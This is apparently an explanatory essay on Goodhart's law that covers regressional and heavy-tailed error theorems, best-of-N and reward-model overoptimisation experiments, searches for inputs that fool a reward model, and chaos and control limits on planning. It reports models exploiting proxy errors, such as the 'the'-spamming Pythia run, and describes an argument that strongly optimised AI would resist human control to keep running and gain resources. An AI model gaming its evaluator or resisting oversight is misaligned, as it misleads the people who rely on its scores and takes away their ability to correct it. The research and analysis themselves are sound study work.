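Researchers often group these failures using a scheme from Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*:

- *Regressional*: selecting for a high score also selects for errors that raise the score. The optimiser's curse is an example.
- *Extremal*: very high scores come from unusual conditions in which the score no longer tracks the goal as it did before. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for.
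- *Causal*: acting on the basis of the score changes how the score and the goal are related. Someone who builds many windmills where a model predicts strong wind may slow the wind enough to make the model wrong.
- *Adversarial*: other agents exploit the score for their own ends. In a story about colonial India, the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

Regressional and extremal effects can occur when an agent only selects among options. Causal effects require someone to intervene in the world, and adversarial effects require another agent with different goals.

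The theorems with independent errors cover regressional effects, including severe ones from heavy tails. The examples with dependent errors begin to cover extremal effects, because scores and values are related differently among the options with extreme scores. None of the theorems covers causal or adversarial effects, because they treat the options, their true values and their scores as fixed before the agent selects. If depot managers learn that the parcel program favours depots that report short loading times, they may start to misreport those times, which would change the distribution of errors in response to the search.

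Researchers disagree about how much this omission matters. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) expects causal effects to look much like regressional ones in its experiments. For example, a reward model might learn to favour long answers because informative answers are often long, and training would then make answers longer without making them better. The paper leaves out adversarial effects because its models could not manipulate their scores, and it warns that its trends may break down for more capable models. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of Goodhart's law*, call causality a central question in formalising the law.

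*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* disputes the categories themselves. It argues that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful, and that regressional effects do not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection has some merit, because the original law was about regularities that collapse, whereas under a regressional effect with normally distributed errors, the agent gets less than it expected but still gains from searching.

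### Two readings of the same theorems

In every theorem here, as in the equation M = V + error, V could be the agent's own objective or what people value.

| Errors | If V is the agent's own objective | If V is what people value |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, with light tails | More search makes the agent better at achieving its aims | People keep gaining, despite the flawed proxy |
| Independent and exponential | More search eventually stops helping the agent | People keep what they gained early on, but gain no more |
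| Independent, with heavy tails | The agent ends up choosing no better than at random | People lose the early gains and get an average option |
| Largest for the worst options | The agent defeats its own aims | People can get the worst outcomes available |

The third row matters most for arguments about catastrophe. If a proxy for human values has heavy-tailed errors that are independent of those values, even an agent that is very good at finding high scores only brings people back to the average option. How bad that is depends on where the options come from. An average delivery plan may be acceptable, but an average way of rearranging all the matter on Earth would kill everyone. More search can make things worse than average only if the errors are related to the values, as in the last row.

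The agent's incentives also depend on where the error is. An agent that makes errors in estimating its own objective has a reason to check whether its highest estimates are unreliable, because it loses when they are wrong. It has no such reason when the error is in the proxy, because it is pursuing the proxy score, which keeps rising even as people become worse off.

### Do the theorems justify a limit on optimisation?

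Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, use these results to argue that developers need a principled limit on how far they optimise general-purpose AI systems. Their argument has five steps:

1. Training never produces a model that fully satisfies its training objective.
2. The training objective never fully captures what the developers want.
3. Under strong optimisation, gaps like these can make higher scores go with worse results.
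4. This is the plausible default for general-purpose AI.
5. Nobody can tell in advance where the harm begins, so a limit is necessary.

To support the opening claim, Maier and colleagues divide a model's shortfall into three parts, which arise because the model may be unable to represent the ideal solution, its training data are finite, and training stops before it finds the best fit to the data. They say that none of the parts can be negative, but the third can, because stopping early sometimes makes a model perform better on new data. The total shortfall still cannot be negative, and it is hardly ever zero in practice. But it might be very small, and the argument includes no estimate of its size.

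Few people would dispute that objectives are incomplete, though this claim rests on experience rather than proof. The theorems prove that strong optimisation *can* do harm, but only for particular distributions, as Maier and colleagues acknowledge.

The fourth step of the argument goes beyond the mathematics. Maier and colleagues argue that avoiding a strong Goodhart effect requires the errors to have a thinner tail than the goal. They think this is unlikely, because an AI system's behaviour can go wrong in many ways that the objective doesn't constrain.

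However, more search can keep helping even when true value has a thinner tail than the errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that true value grows without limit if it has no upper limit, the errors are independent, and their tails shrink faster than any exponential. In the normal model, more search also keeps helping when the errors are ten times as large as the differences between options, though very slowly. A large number of possible faults does not imply a heavy tail, because the sum of many small, independent faults is often close to normal. Heavy tails could come from faults that compound one another, or from feedback between a system and its users, but someone would have to show that this happens.

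Maier and colleagues would have a stronger case if they relied instead on dependence between the errors and the true value. When an AI system raises its score by sacrificing something its objective leaves out, the errors are largest where the true value is lowest. The examples with dependent errors prove that this can be disastrous even with fairly light tails, but they don't establish how common it is.

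If nobody can locate the point where more search becomes harmful, and crossing it might be irreversible, there is a reasonable case for stopping early. Maier and colleagues suggest stopping training early to leave a safety margin, or restricting what the model can represent. But it is hard to say how strict these limits should be without knowing where harm begins, so a given limit might be far too loose or far stricter than necessary.

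The paper also applies the same theorems to the gap between the training objective and what developers want, and to the gap between the training objective and the version of it that the model learns from finite data. It then argues that a strongly optimised system would resist human control, because staying in operation and gaining resources help with almost any goal. This argument requires a system that is good at pursuing *some* goal. A model that fails at its training objective because it has learned a different goal, and pursues that goal competently, would still be dangerous. But a model can also fail because it misjudges which of its plans will work, and then it would be bad at resisting control too. The theorems treat both failures as the same error term, so we can't use them to predict which kind strong optimisation would produce.

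## What happens when AI systems search hard against an imperfect evaluator?

The theorems allow almost any outcome, depending on the distribution of the evaluator's errors, so we need experiments to learn what happens in practice. Language models are convenient for this because a model can write ten thousand answers to one question and a program can keep the one with the highest score. The hard part is measuring each answer's true quality. Some researchers use problems with known solutions, while others use a large model in place of human judges or add errors with a known distribution themselves.

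### Finding a correct answer and picking it out

When a problem has a right answer, a search can fail because none of the N attempts is correct or because the system picks a wrong attempt over a correct one. *Coverage* is the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, and more attempts can only raise it. Whether the system then picks a correct attempt depends on the evaluator.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, had Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct make 10,000 attempts at each of 128 problems from MATH, a set of mathematics word problems. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. They then tried common ways of choosing a final answer without knowing the solution, such as taking the most frequent answer or the one that a reward model scored highest. With the method that improved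 most over the same range, the share of problems answered correctly rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

Coverage probably overstates what a model can work out, because an attempt counts as correct if its final answer is right, and with 10,000 attempts some answers could be right by luck. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solves 0.27% of MATH problems on the first attempt but reaches 57% coverage with 10,000 attempts.

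Coverage also grows more slowly than one would expect from a model's average success rate. Iyengar (2026) reanalysed the same data in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would cover 96% of them, but they actually cover 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Adding attempts from a different model gives only limited help, because models tend to fail on the same problems. The success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B have a correlation of 0.80 across problems.

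### Exact checkers

Lean is a program that reads a proof in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows from the rules. With a checker like this, a system never picks a wrong proof when a correct one is among its candidates, so its success rate equals its coverage, the share of problems for which it generates at least one correct proof.

More search then solves more problems. Brown and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, given enough attempts at each of 130 problems in Lean, solved more of them than the much stronger GPT-4o did in a single attempt. Over wide ranges, each tenfold increase in attempts raised the share of problems solved by a roughly constant number of percentage points. The paper also cites AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, which kept improving up to a million attempts per problem.

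Searching with a weak model can also be cheaper than making one attempt with a strong model. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, five attempts per fault with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 29.62% of the faults for $10.80 in total. One attempt per fault with GPT-4o solved 24.00% for $39. With 250 attempts, the DeepSeek model solved 56%, while the best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt. The checker was each project's own test suite, which is less reliable than Lean.

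These AI models are old, but the principle does not depend on which model is used. In the parcel company example with normal distributions, a program with an accuracy of 0.1 could never search widely enough to match a perfect judge choosing from a thousand plans. With an exact checker, an agent with poor judgement can make up for it by making more attempts.

However, a checker can't find an answer that the generator never writes. None of the eight Pythia models solved any problem from the programming set CodeContests, even with 10,000 attempts each. An exact checker also guarantees only that an answer meets the objective as written. If a mathematician translates a conjecture into Lean incorrectly, the system may find a valid proof of the wrong statement.

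### Checkers that accept some wrong answers

Most checkers are less strict than Lean. A test suite, for example, runs a program on a limited set of inputs, so a faulty program can pass every test.

Iyengar gives a formula for what happens next. Suppose each attempt at a problem is correct with probability p. The checker accepts a correct attempt with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. The system submits a random attempt from those that the checker accepted. Let s = tp + f(1 − p), the chance that the checker accepts any given attempt. Then

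chance of submitting a correct answer = (tp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor is the share of accepted attempts that are correct. The second is the chance that the checker accepts at least one attempt, which approaches 1 as N grows. The first factor does not depend on N, so it sets a ceiling that more search cannot raise.

The table applies the formula to 1,000 attempts, with checkers that accept every correct answer but differ in how many wrong ones they accept. Each entry is the chance that the system submits a correct answer.

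| Chance that one attempt is correct | Exact checker | Accepts 1 wrong answer in 1,000 | Accepts 1 wrong answer in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 99% | 69% |
| 1% | 100% | 91% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 63% | 43% | 2% |

A checker that is good enough for easy problems can be nearly useless for hard ones. For most submitted answers to be correct, the checker must accept wrong answers less often than the generator produces right ones. This is hard to achieve when a large search is meant to find something the generator almost never produces.

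The formula also shows why small searches can look better than they are. An imperfect checker lowers the chance of success by at most N × f. With five attempts and f at 1 in 1,000, that is at most half a percentage point, which is too small to notice, so the ceiling becomes visible only with more attempts.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had already found such a ceiling on two programming benchmarks with thin test suites, HumanEval and MBPP. They concluded that no number of attempts would let a weak model match the single-attempt accuracy of a sufficiently strong one. Brown and colleagues' weak models did overtake strong ones, but their programming experiments used the same tests to identify successful attempts and to assign the final grade, so a faulty program that passed counted as a solution.

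Stroebl and colleagues also found that if a wrong submission does harm, the best number of attempts is often below ten. This is likely because the system solves most of the easy problems in its first few attempts and then works mainly on hard ones, where most of the answers the checker accepts are wrong.

Such mistakes can also carry over into later models. *FUSE* (2026), which combines several checkers without labelled answers, notes that developers use repeated sampling and imperfect checking to train language models as well as to run them. A wrong solution that passes the check can become a training example.

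Adding more judges may not fix a weak checker. Iyengar found that about a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500, another set of mathematics problems, were accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges. A majority vote raises the ceiling only if it increases the ratio of correct to wrong answers among those accepted. Suppose half of all attempts are correct, and one judge accepts 90% of the correct attempts and 30% of the wrong ones, which gives a ceiling of 75%. If a majority of several judges accepts 95% and 34%, the ceiling falls slightly, to 74%. Real judges behaved like this on MATH-500, but not on GPQA, a test of science questions.

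Voting on the answers themselves has a similar limit. After a few hundred votes, it is usually clear which answer the model gives most often, and more votes only confirm it. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves that on some problems voting never closes the gap to the best answer, even if an exact reward function weights the votes. In *From Discovery to Decision* (2026), a permutation step broke up repeated errors, which raised the accuracy of one model's majority vote by 21.1 percentage points on the Word16 task but barely changed the accuracy of its individual answers. We therefore can't predict much about a large search from an evaluator's average accuracy unless we also know how often its errors repeat.

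Developers can at least measure these errors and plan around them. Iyengar's method estimates the error rates from a small set of labelled problems, then decides how many attempts to make and how much checking to do. On new problems it came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule in the comparison fell at least 2.5 points short of it in at least one case.

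### Reward models and the fall in quality

Most requests to a language model, such as requests for advice, have no answer that a program can check. For these, developers rely on reward models, which learn to score answers by training on people's comparisons of answers.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran the founding experiment on searching hard against an imperfect evaluator in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Measuring the true quality of enough answers would have taken a huge number of human ratings, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict those comparisons. They then optimised answers for a proxy's score and tracked how the gold score changed.

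The gold score rose at first and later fell. Two simple curves described it:

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here R is the average gain in gold score over the original model, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from that model. The constant α determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and β determines how strongly further optimisation lowers it. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 6 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

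The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. Because d grows so slowly with N, the decline is very gradual. If quality peaked at a thousand answers, the curve would not return to its starting point until about 50 billion. (That is far beyond anything the experiment tested.)

Optimising against larger proxies led to higher gold scores, and the constants changed smoothly with proxy size, so Gao and colleagues could predict the peak for each size. More training data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same, although Gao and colleagues had expected the larger model to exploit the proxy's errors sooner. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement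 learning had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, but they warned that this result might depend on the training settings.

Later work has confirmed the rise and fall in other settings. Some training methods learn directly from pairs of answers and have no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found over-optimisation in these methods too, using GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. The 2022 curve for reinforcement learning fitted their results well, and a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-N curve, fitted about equally well.

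Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the gold scores of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M answers, and it carries no information about any other answer. However many answers the system generates, it can therefore do no better than pick the best of those 2M. This gives a limit of the same form as the one for the best of N draws:

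gain in gold score ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

K is the KL divergence that the developers allow, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. When K is small, the amount of search limits the gain, but beyond a certain point the data limit it, and more search cannot help.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to new prompts, and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, a curve based on ln M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained only 57.1%. The experiment therefore hardly distinguishes the first two, although the square root did significantly better for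 the larger proxies.

On either curve, the benefit of adding more data shrinks very quickly. If every answer is relevant to every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the theoretical limit by only 37%. The limit may not apply exactly to real reward models, because they can generalise from one answer to similar ones, which the theory largely leaves out. Aouad and colleagues imitated reinforcement learning by giving more weight to high-scoring answers in a fixed pool, rather than training a language model against the proxies. They have not yet tested the rule with human judgements.

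The proxy score keeps rising after the gold score starts to fall, so these experiments are evidence about badly specified objectives rather than about agents that misjudge their own objectives.

### Why quality falls

Gao and colleagues pointed out that if a proxy's errors were normally distributed and unrelated to quality, the gold score would always rise with the proxy score. It didn't, so the errors either have heavier tails or are related to quality.

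The newest evidence suggests that an evaluator's errors are related to the quality of the answers it scores. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model. The problems have known solutions, so the researchers could compare the scores of correct and wrong answers. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers were often more spread out.

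The wider spread is enough to make a long search fail. Suppose both sets of scores are normally distributed, with averages μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w for correct and wrong answers. Among N answers, the highest scores are roughly

best correct answer: μ_c + σ_c√(2 ln N)

best wrong answer: μ_w + σ_w√(2 ln N)

When N is small, the averages decide which is higher, and correct answers usually win. When N is large, the spreads decide. If σ_w is greater than σ_c, the best wrong answer catches up at about

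N* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

Beyond that point the system picks wrong answers more and more often, until its success rate falls to zero, which is worse than picking an answer at random. The strange delivery plans with larger errors harm the parcel company in the same way.

N* is very sensitive to the difference in spread. Suppose correct answers score one unit higher on average than wrong ones, and the correct answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the wrong answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, N* is about 7 answers. At 1.25 it is about 3,000, and at 1.1 it is about 5 × 10^21, which no real search will reach. A slightly wider spread among wrong answers can therefore be harmless in practice.

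Yano and colleagues saw success rise and then fall in some of their real data, but in other cases it kept rising or levelled off. They also tried stopping the search once they estimated from the scores that it had passed N*, which does not require knowing which answers are correct. This gave better results with fewer answers on the problems where success fell, but brought no improvement where success kept rising.

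Heavy tails are the other possible explanation, and Kwa and colleagues looked for them in two reward models. One, based on Pythia 1.4B, scored 30,000 strings of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and its scores were roughly normally distributed. So were the scores that the other, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to interpret, with a somewhat heavier tail than a normal distribution. If a model's scores have light tails, its errors probably do too, though heavy tails in quality and in error could cancel out.

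Kwa and colleagues concluded that the fall in Gao and colleagues' experiment probably came from errors related to quality, but they could not rule out that OpenAI's reward models have heavier tails than the ones they measured. Yano and colleagues found larger errors on wrong answers, which makes Kwa and colleagues' explanation more plausible because it is one way errors can be related to quality. However, those results come from different reward models and from problems with known solutions.

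### What heavy-tailed errors would do

Kwa and colleagues also ran two experiments with heavy tails they built in themselves. In the first, they drew true values and errors from known distributions and kept the option with the highest sum, searching up to 65,536 options. True values had a standard deviation of 2 and errors 1, which gives an accuracy of about 0.89 and would usually count as good judgement.

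With normal errors, the true value of the chosen option rose throughout. They also ran six combinations with log-normal or Student-t errors. In five of them, true value began to fall somewhere between about a hundred and a thousand options. In the sixth, Kwa and colleagues put the peak at around 100,000, which is beyond their largest search. The theorem on heavy-tailed errors guarantees that the decline comes eventually, but this experiment could not show it. With errors from a Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite, search never gave a clear improvement over a random choice. (An accuracy of 0.89 does not apply in that case, because the standard deviation of the errors is not finite.)

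In their second experiment, Kwa and colleagues tested whether training would find one of the models described in their theorem on KL divergence, which get an enormous score while staying close to the original model. They trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, by reinforcement learning. They used an ordinary reward model's score as the measure of true quality, and added a heavy-tailed error that depended on how many times the word "the" appeared. The training program adjusted the KL penalty to keep the divergence near 0.5.

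Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text but used "the" somewhat too often. Later, the proxy score passed a billion and the word dominated its answers. Ordinary training can therefore produce this failure even with a KL target in place. But the experimenters had put a large, easily exploited error in the score, so the result is not evidence that real reward models contain such errors. They also acknowledge that limiting the reward would have prevented the failure.

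### Searching over a model's inputs

Best-of-N is limited to answers that a language model would plausibly write. A more aggressive method searches directly for the input that an evaluator scores highest, even if nothing would normally produce it.

Kwa and colleagues searched for a string of tokens that the reward model Starling 7B-alpha would score highly. Their program started with a string of 133 tokens and changed it over 1,000 rounds to raise its score. The best string scored 2.24, while the average answer from the chat model Llama 2 scored 0.33. But the probability of Llama 2 writing that string is about e^(−1340), or roughly e^(−10) per token, which is close to the probability of picking each token at random from its vocabulary of 32,000. Kwa and colleagues did not report any human rating of the string, but text that improbable is unlikely to be a good answer.

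The search found a string unlike the text the reward model was trained on, but its score was not enormous. A language model that produced this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from Llama 2, and its average score would be only about 0.02 higher. Choosing high-scoring ordinary answers raises the average score far more for the same divergence. However, there are more than 10^2000 possible strings, and a better search might find much higher scores.

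Engineers face the same problem when they use a learned model to design a protein or a material, because nothing in nature restricts the search to designs similar to those the model was trained on. In an example with invented numbers, a laboratory adds a metal to an alloy. Adding x% changes the alloy's strength by 12x − x² units, so the best amount is 6%, which gives a gain of 36. The engineers don't know this formula. They have tested 0%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 4%, and the straight line that best fits their results is 2 + 8x.

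The line is never wrong by more than 2 units on the tested alloys, and its accuracy on them is 0.99. But if a program searches all amounts up to 20%, it picks 20%, because the line keeps rising. The predicted gain is 162, but the alloy gets weaker by 160. With the same line, a program that searched only up to 6% would have found the best alloy.

A conservative estimate lowers the score of designs that are far from the tested ones. If the program subtracts 10 units for each percentage point above 4%, it picks 4% and gains 32 units, which is 89% of the best possible gain, but it never finds the best alloy, at 6%. If it subtracts only 5 units per point, the adjusted score still rises with x and the program picks 20% again.

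For reward models, Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which pessimistic scores, or groups of reward models, reduced over-optimisation. According to the title of one study, groups of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem. In the alloy example, the engineers could choose a sensible penalty if they knew how quickly the true curve bends, but they have no data on that.

### Long plans in the open world

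The longest tasks in these experiments are software repairs. To fix a bug in SWE-bench Lite, the model reads and edits code over many steps, but the repair changes only one file, and a test suite can grade it immediately. Most of the other experiments use a single answer to a single question. Yano and colleagues studied only problems with a checkable solution and left open-ended tasks to future work.

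A failed attempt in these experiments also uses only computing time, because the system can discard it and start again. The parcel company can't try out a thousand plans for next year and keep the best one, so it has to choose by forecasting how each would turn out. The evaluator in the experiments scores a finished proof, program or reply, so the results measure evaluation error and provide almost no evidence about prediction error.

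The evaluators also stayed the same throughout each search. A company carrying out a year-long plan can see how the first month went and revise the plan, so it does not have to rely entirely on the highest forecast. But it cannot undo a depot closure the way a program can reset a file. These experiments do not show how much such feedback would make up for errors in the original plan, or how often the damage would be done before the feedback arrived.

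## How far can any planner predict and steer the world?

Even a planner that reasons perfectly can make bad forecasts, because some systems magnify errors too small to measure. In these *chaotic* systems, a tiny difference in starting conditions grows exponentially until the outcomes have almost nothing in common.

### Twelve collisions

Part of a pinball table has three round disks arranged in a triangle. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two is at least 5 cm. A ball moves among them without losing speed and bounces off them like light off a mirror. How far ahead can a player predict the ball's path?

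Imagine two balls on parallel paths that are a tiny distance d apart.

1. They hit the first disk at slightly different points. Seen from the centre of the disk, these points are at least d/R apart (as an angle in radians).
2. The bounce doubles this difference, because a ball turns through twice the angle at which it strikes. The two paths now diverge at an angle of at least 2d/R.
3. By the time the balls have crossed the gap to the next disk, they are at least 2Ld/R apart, which is 5d.

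Each collision therefore multiplies the uncertainty by at least five. If the player knows the ball's position to within 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, the uncertainty after 12 collisions is at least 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so the player can't tell whether the ball will hit or miss the next disk. More thought won't help, because the geometry is already simple and the player lacks information about where the ball started.

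Knowing the position ten times more precisely lets a player predict only about 1.4 more collisions (ln 10 / ln 5). A player who knows the position to a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three collisions, and one who knows it a million times more precisely can predict about twelve.

The same relationship holds for chaotic systems in general. If an initial error δ₀ grows as δ₀e^(λt), it reaches the largest tolerable error Δ at time

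T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ₀)

T is the prediction horizon, and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast errors grow. Each tenfold improvement in measurement adds the same amount of time to the horizon, so a planner must keep multiplying its effort to extend it further.

### Does a short horizon mean a low ceiling?

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, question the common assumption that nearly every domain has plenty of *headroom*, the distance between the best human performance at a task and the best possible performance. They point out that a task can have little headroom because people are already almost perfect at it, as they are at tic-tac-toe, or because it is so hard that even an unlimited intelligence would do it badly. They argue that chaos makes some tasks hard in this way. If a planner cannot predict a system reliably, it cannot base plans on those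 predictions, so extra intelligence becomes much less useful.

Heninger and Johnson's main example is the weather. Simulations predict it fairly well for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate. Forecasts have improved at a steady rate over the years, and Heninger and Johnson guess that this came from applying exponentially more computing power to an exponentially harder problem.

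Heninger and Johnson also apply the argument to people. Individual neurons and small networks of neurons sometimes behave chaotically. If this chaos makes some human behaviour unpredictable, a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate someone precisely over a long period. They say that nobody yet knows whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic.

Their claim is narrower than it may sound. They accept that many tasks leave ample room for improvement, and that a superintelligence might find patterns people have missed. They also accept that the long-run statistics of a simple chaotic system can be predictable when its exact path is not, as with the climate and the weather. In some chaotic systems, however, the statistics also change unpredictably.

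A planner can be much better than a human even if unpredictable events limit its accuracy, as the parcel company shows. Suppose half of the variation in profit between plans comes from storms on the particular roads each plan uses, and nobody can forecast those storms. Then even a planner that works out everything else perfectly has an accuracy (ρ) of about 0.71. In the earlier normal model, it earns £2.29 million on average when choosing among a thousand plans. That is less than the £3.24 million a planner who could foresee every storm would earn, but 41% more than the £1.62 million a human planner with an accuracy of 0.5 would earn.

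### Why unpredictable systems can still be steerable

Chaos theory doesn't show that people are already close to the limit of planning ability, because it doesn't show that they have found nearly all the predictable structure in the world. A stronger version of the chaos argument is that planning requires prediction and chaos is common, so no superintelligence could plan much better than people do. But both premises apply equally to humans, and if they ruled out effective planning, they would also rule out the Moon landings.

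The argument also assumes that a planner must predict a system to get what it wants from it. Skilled pinball players do very well without predicting a dozen collisions. They catch the ball on a flipper, let it settle, and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to them. They avoid the disks as far as they can. In general, if one action leads to a chaotic system and another leads reliably to a good result, a planner can take the second without learning anything about the chaos.

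When a planner cannot avoid an unstable system, it may be able to stabilise it. A pendulum balanced upside down falls over because any small tilt grows exponentially. But if a motor shakes the pivot up and down fast enough, the pendulum stays upright. For a pendulum of length ℓ whose pivot moves a small distance a either side of its middle position, the condition is

a²ω² > 2gℓ

where ω is 2π times the number of shakes per second and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A 20 cm pendulum needs about 32 shakes per second if the pivot moves 1 cm each way. The motor doesn't measure the pendulum or predict anything, and with a little friction the pendulum settles upright even after a small push.

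Most systems need a controller that watches and reacts. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, simulated one using the logistic map, a simple equation that can produce chaos:

next x = r × x × (1 − x)

With r at 3.7825, x jumps around unpredictably between 0 and 1. If x landed exactly on one value, about 0.736, it would stay there forever, but any small error grows by a factor of about 1.78 at each step. Once x comes close to this value, Touchette and Lloyd's controller changes r slightly at each step in proportion to the error. These changes, each less than 2% of r, make each error about 0.42 times the size of the last. In their simulation, the controller starts at step 50 and holds x almost still until they switch it off at step 150, when the chaos returns at once.

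In this example, the sensitivity that makes long forecasts fail also gives a small push at the right moment a large effect, so small pushes are enough to control the system. The same method would work on the pinball table if the player could nudge the ball between collisions. To keep the ball within 1 mm of its intended path, the player would have to measure and correct its position to within 0.2 mm each time, and could then continue indefinitely. Without corrections, keeping the ball that close for a thousand collisions would require an initial precision about 10^699 times finer than a millimetre.

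Turbulent fluids are chaotic too, and engineers can still influence them. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) develops a theory of control for chaotic systems and applies it to reducing drag in a turbulent flow along a wall, using sensors and actuators that respond to the flow.

### Short forecasts in place of long ones

Social and economic plans raise the same issue, though correcting them takes longer and costs more. In their paper *Prediction*, Millner and Heyen (2021) modelled a decision-maker who adjusts to a changing environment and pays a cost for each adjustment. They found that short-run predictability can matter much more than long-run predictability, even when adjustment is expensive, the decision-maker cares a lot about the future, and the long run is very uncertain. This is because a decision-maker who can adjust later will have newer forecasts by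 then. The American Economic Association, in a summary of the paper, applies this to local officials preparing for climate change, who may benefit more from better short-term forecasts than from longer-range models.

Suppose the number of vans the parcel company needs changes each month by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 10 vans. If the company fixes its fleet in January for the next twelve months, its typical mismatch over the year (the root mean square) is about 25 vans. A long-range forecast that removed half the variance from each month's change would reduce the mismatch to 18. Resizing the fleet every month to match the previous month's need would reduce it to 10, without any forecast.

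Monthly resizing works only because the company can hire and return vans cheaply. It still has to get irreversible steps right in advance, such as closing a depot. Feedback is also useless if it arrives after the damage is done, or if the planner loses contact with the system, as the end of the logistic map simulation showed. So the value of long forecasts depends heavily on how many of a plan's steps are irreversible.

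Other agents can also make themselves hard to predict. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random will on average win a third of the rounds, draw a third and lose a third, however clever the opponent is. But this limit holds only if both players move at the same time. Engineers at the University of Tokyo built a robot that wins without predicting anything. Its high-speed camera recognises the human player's hand as it forms a shape, and the robot makes the winning shape before the human can notice the delay. A planner that can observe and act fast enough may therefore escape a limit that would hold under the expected rules.

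### What a bit of observation can add

Feedback seems to substitute for prediction, so it would help to know how much control a given amount of observation can provide. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit in 2000. They measured control by how much it reduces a system's *entropy*, which is the uncertainty about its state in bits. If the possible states have probabilities p, the entropy is

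H = −Σ p log₂ p

A system that is equally likely to be in any of eight states has an entropy of 3 bits, and a system whose state is known for certain has an entropy of 0. A controller that moves the system from any of the eight states into a single one therefore reduces the system's entropy by 3 bits.

Some controllers do this without observing the system. Earplugs reduce noise whatever the sound is, while noise-cancelling headphones listen to the sound and produce an opposite wave. Touchette and Lloyd call the first kind of control "open-loop" and the second "closed-loop". *Proof Explained*, a guide to the theorem, uses the plainer words "blind" and "sighted". The theorem is

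entropy reduction ≤ B + I

Here B is the largest entropy reduction that any blind controller could achieve with the same set of actions, from any initial distribution over states. I is the *mutual information* between the system's initial state and the controller's action, which is the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about that state.

The proof is short:

1. Sort the cases by which action the controller takes. Within each group, the action is fixed, so the controller is doing what a blind one would do to the states in that group.
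2. Within each group, the entropy can therefore fall by at most B.
3. Sorting the cases by action had already reduced the average entropy by I, by the definition of mutual information.
4. Mixing the groups back together cannot lower the entropy. The total reduction is therefore at most B + I.

Touchette and Lloyd's simplest example has one bit. Suppose a railway switch points left or right with equal probability, and the controller's goal is to make it point left using a button that flips it. If the controller cannot see the switch, pressing the button doesn't change the odds, so B is 0. If it can see the switch, it presses the button only when the switch points right, so the switch always ends up pointing left. One bit of observation removes one bit of uncertainty, the most the theorem allows.

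In Touchette and Lloyd's noisy version of the example, the sensor is wrong 11% of the time, so it provides only half a bit of information. The switch then points the wrong way 11% of the time, and its entropy falls by half a bit. If the controller instead had a button that always set the switch to the left, it could remove the whole bit of uncertainty without using the sensor, and B would be 1.

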